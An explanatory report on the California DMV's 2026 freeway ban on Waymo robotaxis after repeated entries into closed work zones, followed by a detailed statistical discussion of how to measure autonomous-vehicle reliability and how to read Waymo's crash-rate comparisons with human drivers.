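The California DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November and announced the restriction six days later. It covers the deployment permit, under which Waymo carries paying passengers, and the driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

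California had updated its rules in April. The DMV can now restrict fleet size, location, speed and operation in certain weather when public safety requires it, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). These restrictions give the department an alternative to suspending a whole permit, which it did to Cruise in 2023. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that the DMV can escalate its response to repeated or severe traffic violations, up to suspension or revocation.

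New entrants also face stricter requirements. Most companies must drive 50,000 autonomous miles with a test driver before driverless testing, and another 50,000 without one before deployment. They must also describe their safety case, which the DMV may discuss with outside experts, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Driving those distances would show little about how a system handles work zones, since Waymo had driven far more than that before its cars entered the closures.

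Because of the ban, Waymo now has to convince the DMV that a repair is good enough. The pause of May and June seems to have been Waymo's own restriction, which the company could end when it was satisfied. The permit apparently continued to allow freeways during the pause, because Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), from August, still gives the domain that the DMV had approved in November 2025.

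Koopman welcomed the ban and called it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before," according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He also pointed out that airport trips, a large part of the potential business, depend on freeways. This gives Waymo a strong reason to repair the fault, but also a reason to return to freeways early, so it is useful for someone outside the company to decide the timing.

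The DMV and Waymo describe the same events very differently. The DMV's account implies that the repair had failed. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars repeatedly entered places where people were working. It stressed that the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action for similar incidents in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

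Waymo points out that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, but this is weak evidence that the behaviour is safe. If one entry in 50 injured someone, 24 entries would still have about a 62% chance of injuring nobody. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson called the two November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". A careful operator should record events, restrict the cars and file a recall, as Waymo did. But the standard steps also include checking that the previous repair worked, and Waymo fell short on that step.

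### Whether the later entries had the same cause

The thirteen entries of spring and the eleven of autumn all put a driverless car in a closed freeway lane, but it is less certain that they had the same cause. The six cars in Phoenix missed signs at ramps. The seven in the Bay Area drove between cones, and Waymo never said publicly how much of the fault lay in recognition or in priorities. The car on Interstate 280 encountered moving police cars, and there may have been no cones to recognise. Software that handled every work zone correctly could still treat a traffic break as a group of slow vehicles to overtake.

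The cone-marked closures are harder to separate. The entries of 9 November closely resemble those of 18 May, and Tiền Phong attributes the first eight autumn events to a failure to recognise closed lanes correctly, one of the two causes Waymo named in June. Recall 26E086 also includes cars with the newer sixth-generation system, so Waymo evidently does not think the problem is limited to the older sensors. Most likely, the June update fixed the problem for some closure layouts but not others, and the traffic break exposed a separate weakness.

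Waymo could test this by running earlier and later versions of its software on its own recordings. If the software from before June makes the same error on the October recordings as the later release, the repair was incomplete. If the older software stays out of the lanes and the later release drives in, an update has made the cars worse. If both drive in despite detecting the closure correctly, the software's priorities are wrong, and more training to recognise cones won't help. Running the current release on the 18 May recordings would show whether it still handles the closures that prompted the first recall.

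Road workers are in the same danger whichever explanation is right. The DMV's condition for lifting the ban covers work zones and emergency vehicles in general, not just one error. By early December, Waymo had not announced a final remedy for the closed lanes, and the ban was still in force.

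## Measuring whether reliability improves or declines

If a failure doesn't recur after a repair, it may have become rarer, or the cars may not have driven far enough for it to happen again. How far they must drive to distinguish the two depends mainly on how rare the failure is.

### The rule of three

Suppose an event happens λ times per mile on average, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving *n* miles without the event is e^(−λ*n*), which falls to 5% when λ*n* is about 3. If the rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean record over *n* miles would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the rate, and call this the rule of three:

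upper bound after *n* miles without an event ≈ 3 / *n*

The rule applies to encounters as well as miles. To show that a repaired car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, an operator needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim requires about 4,700 encounters in total.

The best-known use of this calculation is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They started from the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. They calculated that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Reported injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about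 4 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for the injury rate.

Measuring a death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and record about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving them before sale.

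Fleets have grown since then. At Waymo's late-2026 pace of 6 million miles a week, 275 million miles takes about 46 weeks. A fleet can now drive far enough for the simplest version of the test, but its software changes several times during that period.

The rule also assumes that miles are independent, but cars with the same software tend to succeed or fail together at the same place, as Waymo's did in freeway work zones. The real upper bound for a fleet is therefore higher than 3/*n*.

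### How much driving reveals a decline

Suppose engineers know the past rate of an event and want to detect a doubling. They choose an alarm level that the event count would reach at most 5% of the time if the rate had not changed, and they want an 80% chance of raising the alarm if the rate has doubled.

Detecting a doubling of the event rate takes roughly the distance in which nine events were expected at the old rate. If the rate hasn't changed, the chance of 15 or more events over that distance is about 4%, so 15 is a suitable alarm level. If the rate has doubled, the expected number is 18, and the chance of reaching 15 is about 79%.

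| Old rate of the event | Miles needed to notice a doubling | Time at 6 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| Once per million miles | 9 million | 11 days |
| Once per 10 million miles | 90 million | 15 weeks |
| Once per 100 million miles | 900 million | nearly 3 years |

Smaller declines in reliability are much harder to detect. Detecting a 20% rise in an event's rate takes enough driving to expect about 170 events at the old rate, or 170 million miles if the event used to happen once per million miles. Engineers also rarely know the old rate exactly. If they have to estimate it from a period as long as the new one, detecting a doubling takes about 18 expected events instead of nine.

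These figures are why operators track hard braking, near misses and traffic violations as well as injuries. They can detect a doubling in these more common events within days, but common events may not rise and fall with injuries. For example, if a software release makes vehicles brake less sharply, they could make fewer hard stops but hit more pedestrians.

### What a new release does to the old evidence

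If an operator installs a new release after 200 million incident-free miles, those miles should count only in part as evidence that the new release is reliable. None of them tested the new software, though most of the behaviour probably carries over. Counting them in full would ignore the risk that an update introduces faults. The school-bus failures of 2025, for example, began with a release that replaced a working one.

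With Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a degree of confidence based on other evidence, such as simulations and design checks, and updates it as the miles accumulate. The weakness of this approach is that the result depends heavily on the starting confidence when there are few or no failures. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, address this with conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor specifies only part of this starting confidence and then assumes the worst case consistent with it.

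Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before any road testing, that the car has met its design goal of at most ε deaths per mile. Let *p* be the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. In the worst case, a car that has missed the goal has a death rate only just above *p*, because such a car is the hardest to expose. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the car is better than *p* are:

θ / (1 − θ) × e^((*p* − ε)*n*)

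Zhao and colleagues set *p* at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε at a hundredth of it. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who is 90% confident at the start has odds of 9 to 1, so the miles without a death have to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who is only 10% confident starts at 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles, well above RAND's 275 million.

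The method also extends to a new release. Suppose the old release has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new release is no worse, it needs about 19 million miles of its own, or three weeks at Waymo's pace. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million miles, or more than six months. The same mathematics applies when the system moves to another city.

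A very long clean record for the old release can, counterintuitively, increase the distance the new one needs to drive, because the method assumes the worst case. If the old release is nearly perfect, a new release that is worse could still be good or could be dangerous, and the method assumes it is dangerous.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies a similar method to a car whose software stays the same while the season changes from winter to summer. In the paper's example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as much as about 120 summer ones. Adding more winter driving eventually makes almost no difference, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether winter experience applies to summer.

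Somebody still has to justify the 90% or 99% confidence, and an operator has an interest in a high number. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the figure on simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means, and on how often similar claims have proved right in the past. That is reasonable for a system that stops the car when a computer fails, but 99% confidence in a retrained network is harder to justify, since a fix for one situation can cause failures in another.

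The records also have to be detailed enough to distinguish between kinds of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a runtime monitor that can fail by raising false alarms or by missing dangers. If a log counts these failures together, an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion, even when trying to use the data cautiously. The failures are hard to sort because a car that brakes safely leaves no evidence of what would have happened if it had not braked, so engineers have to reconstruct that in simulation.

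### Extrapolating a trend

Reliability-growth models, which software engineers have used for decades, fit a curve to past failures and extend it. In one common form, the total number of failures after *m* million miles is *am*^*b*, where *b* is below 1 if failures are becoming rarer. With *a* = 100 and *b* = 0.5, a fleet has 100 failures in its first million miles and 200 by the end of its fourth. The failure rate at that point is 25 per million miles, half the rate after the first million, and if the trend continues, it will halve again by 16 million.

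Zhao and colleagues fitted such models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when a test driver took over. The models were useful for forecasting the next months of testing, but Zhao and colleagues warn against using them to decide whether a car is safe. Disengagement counts have known defects, and the fitted curve describes the average effect of many updates, while the assessor needs to know about the latest one. If that update has made the car worse, the model keeps predicting improvement until new failures occur, which can take years if the failures are rare.

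### Simulating rare events more often than they happen

A simulator can produce rare events on demand. In importance sampling, engineers make dangerous situations much more common in the simulation than on the road, then reduce their weight in the result by the same factor.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in one of every million ordinary scenes. In simulation, the engineers raise this to one in 100, which is 10,000 times too often. In 100,000 simulated scenes, about 1,000 pedestrians step out, and the software fails 20 times. Each failure counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 20 / 10,000 / 100,000, or one in 50 million scenes. Without importance sampling, the engineers would have to simulate 50 million scenes to expect one failure.

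When testers don't know which scenes to make more common, they can use cross-entropy methods to find them in rounds. After each round, the program shifts its sampling towards the scenes that came closest to failure. Salako and Muhammad note that researchers have used both approaches to test complete driving systems, but that such methods typically need detailed data or validated simulators.

The estimate also depends on the assumed frequency of each situation. If pedestrians step out three times as often as the engineers think, the true rate of failures involving them is three times the estimate. The sample also omits any kind of situation that nobody has thought of. Importance sampling is more dependable for comparing two releases than for estimating the failure rate of one, because an error in the assumed frequency of a situation affects both releases equally. It can reveal a decline before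 the new release drives on real roads, provided the simulator reproduces the situation in which the release got worse.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and regularly compares its crashes with those of human drivers. The comparison through June 2026 covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas. Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it files with NHTSA. It calculates the human crash rate by dividing the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles people drive in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report.

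The intervals in this table come from the crash counts that Waymo's rates imply, using the exact Poisson method that Waymo describes.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 271.3 million | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | −82% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 (0.42–0.74) | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 (0.50–0.87) | 6.71 | −90% |
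| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 (0.66–1.12) | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 (0.26–0.93) | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 (0.33–1.67) | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo counts every crash that involved contact with its car and injured anyone, regardless of fault. Crashes in which any airbag opened were 82% less frequent than in the benchmark. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent, but that figure is based on only three crashes, compared with the 58 implied by the benchmark. With so few crashes, the reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

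The rule of three is useful for the areas where Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes. In Los Angeles, Waymo had no such crashes in 67.1 million miles, so the upper bound on its rate is 3/67.1, or 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, it had none in 8.6 million miles, but the upper bound is 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22, so the data don't rule out that its cars are no safer there than human drivers.

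The reduction also varies with the type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less frequent, with 15 crashes compared to the 404 expected from the benchmark. Front-to-rear injury crashes, which include those where another vehicle hits the Waymo car from behind, were only 48% less frequent. There were 88 of them, nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### What independent researchers found

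The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, repeated the comparison for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles met that standard. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. That is a 68% reduction, but because of chance variation in Waymo's crash count, the true figure could be roughly 60% to 76%.

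IIHS's results for individual cities differ from Waymo's. It found a 76% reduction in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. Part of the difference is that most police-reportable crashes injure nobody. Waymo (2025) also argues that California's police data miss many crashes with only property damage, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. It gave this as a reason for removing police-reported crashes from its safety page in September 2025, but kept them in its downloadable files.

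*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data, so it can include every operator that reports to NHTSA. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a share of driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 that was less than half their share of human drivers' crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the other vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit (interval 5 to 23). For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. This comparison cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often, but it fits Waymo's low crash rates at junctions. Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless-car crashes and Cruise for much of the rest.

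Jang used a language model to classify the operators' written accounts and found that its classifications tended to reflect their point of view. The reports' data on where the vehicles made contact indicated 26 crashes in which the driverless car hit the other party, but the model identified only seven of them from the text. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the contact data. Anyone who judges responsibility from the operators' descriptions alone could make the same mistake.

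### Objections to the comparison

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk drivers and those in old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the criticism that this comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that such braking halves rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes. On those figures, it would prevent about one crash in eight, far below the 82% reduction in the article's title.

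A study of insurance claims, led by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, supports this reply. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). There is no reliable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. If they had half as many injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 64% lower than theirs.

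The correction for unreported crashes accounts for only a small part of Waymo's advantage. Without it, the human crash rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%. In San Francisco, the size of the advantage depends largely on the human benchmark, which is more than three times as high as in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rates in the two cities are close.

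A crash is less likely to injure someone if one of the vehicles is empty. Jang found that 52% of the crashed driverless cars were empty. Among crashes serious enough to compare, 28% of those involving a driverless car injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people inside, their injury rate rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that it counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag point is the stronger reply, because empty seats can't have produced the matching 82% reduction in airbag crashes.

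Waymo chooses the measures, and Koopman argues that summary dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down traffic jams, minor incidents and rare failures, according to Infobae. However, outsiders can check Waymo's calculations using public files, and peer-reviewed journals have published the methods. The IIHS result is smaller but in the same direction. This evidence does not resolve Koopman's objection to what the measures leave out.

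Police crash counts leave out vehicles that nothing touched, so Waymo leaves them out too. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which an SUV tried to get around a Waymo car and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. From the description, it seems that nothing touched the Waymo car. If so, the comparison excludes this crash, whatever part the car played in it. Police would apply the same rule to a human driver who stopped or slowed unexpectedly, but driverless cars may stop or slow unexpectedly more often than people do.

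At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would have had about three fatal outcomes in 271 million miles, which is too few for a comparison, so Waymo doesn't report deaths separately. At least one crash was fatal. According to *Data*, an article on Waymo's record in Phoenix, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and was killed by another car. If that death is counted, RAND's test would require about 435 million miles instead of 275 million. The low number of serious injuries is encouraging, but fatal crashes may have different causes from crashes that injure.

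### Is Waymo's rate falling?

Waymo's injury-crash rate was 0.74 per million miles in an earlier edition of its safety page, 0.71 in the edition with data through March 2026 and 0.67 in the edition with data through June. Each rate is an average over all the driving so far, so it changes slowly. Subtracting one edition's totals from the next edition's gives a better view of recent performance. Between March and June, the totals rose by about 26 injury crashes and 50.7 million miles, or roughly 0.5 crashes per million miles.

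This rate is more than a quarter below the earlier average, but the evidence for an improvement is weak. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in eight. The streets may also have become easier. The March edition reported the same 82% reduction with a higher Waymo rate, so its human benchmark must also have been higher, at 3.8 or more.

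Waymo (2026) reports that the reduction in serious crashes was 92% in the edition covering data through December 2025, 94% in March and 95% in June. All three figures fit the total staying at three serious crashes while the fleet added about 100 million miles. At the earlier rate, the fleet would have had nearly two more on average over those miles, with about a 17% chance of none. Some cases may also be missing, because Waymo marks a crash's severity as unknown until it obtains the police report.

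Over a longer period, Waymo's advantage over human drivers has hardly changed. Its study of its first 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, close to the June 2026 figure of 82%. Waymo has since refined the benchmark, so the two figures are not exactly comparable. They suggest that Waymo kept its crash rate low during a large expansion, but they don't show that each car has become much safer.

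*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) looked for a trend across companies by dividing publicly reported incidents by the autonomous miles driven in California between December 2020 and November 2024. The rate fell slightly, but the change could easily be due to chance. The result is also rough because the incidents came from several states and the miles only from California.

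None of these figures are broken down by software release. Waymo says that dividing the miles would weaken the statistics, which is true for serious crashes. They occur at a rate of three per 271 million miles, so reaching the nine expected events needed to notice a doubling would take more than 800 million miles. But nine expected injury crashes take only about 13 million miles, or just over two weeks of driving in late 2026. Waymo could therefore publish injury rates for each major release, and a doubling would probably be visible.

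### Tesla, Zoox and Baidu

IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. It counted 10 police-reportable crashes for Zoox. That would be a lower rate than Waymo's if Zoox's cars had driven 10 million miles, but far higher than human drivers' rate if the cars had driven only 1 million.

The IIHS data end in 2024, before Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers. Tesla's nearly 10 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) cannot replace robotaxi data, because they reflect the combined performance of the software and an attentive driver. Baidu publishes the distance Apollo Go has driven, but the American reports do not cover its crashes in China, so outsiders cannot repeat the IIHS calculation for it.

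IIHS president David Harkey said the federal system "isn’t good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Mandatory mileage reports, broken down by month and by whether a human was supervising, would fill the largest gap.

### What an average can hide

A fleet's crash rate depends on both how well it drives and where. In this invented example, the cars become 10% safer on every kind of road, but the operator moves more of its driving to more difficult roads.

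| | Share of miles, year 1 | Crashes per million miles, year 1 | Share of miles, year 2 | Crashes per million miles, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier roads | 90% | 0.50 | 60% | 0.45 |
| Harder roads | 10% | 2.00 | 40% | 1.80 |
| Whole fleet | 100% | 0.65 | 100% | 0.99 |

The fleet's rate rises by half although the cars have improved on every type of road. Conversely, an operator could hide a real decline by adding easy miles. Applying each year's rates to the same mix of roads corrects for this. With year 1's mix, the year 2 rate would be 0.585, which shows the 10% improvement.

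Waymo partly achieves this by weighting the human benchmark by neighbourhood. But the weighting relies on where people crash, and roads that are easy for people can be hard for software. Waymo also limits the comparison to ordinary streets because it has too few freeway miles, so its headline figures exclude freeways, where its cars repeatedly entered closed lanes.

A falling overall crash rate can also hide an increase in one kind of crash. Waymo's cumulative count of secondary crashes with injuries, which follow from an earlier collision, rose from 11 in the edition to December 2025 to 23 in June 2026, while its mileage grew by 59%. The rate of these crashes over the added miles was nearly double the earlier rate, even as the overall injury rate fell.

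This may still be chance. If the crash rate had not changed, the added miles would have contained at least 12 of the 23 crashes about one time in ten, and one such result among 11 crash types is unsurprising. Testing properly for a doubling of the earlier rate would take about 140 million miles of new driving, or a little over five months at Waymo's late-2026 pace.

Crash rates do not reflect unsafe behaviour until it causes a crash. Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses more often in autumn 2025, but the company reported no collisions from this behaviour, so the defect did not change its injury rate.
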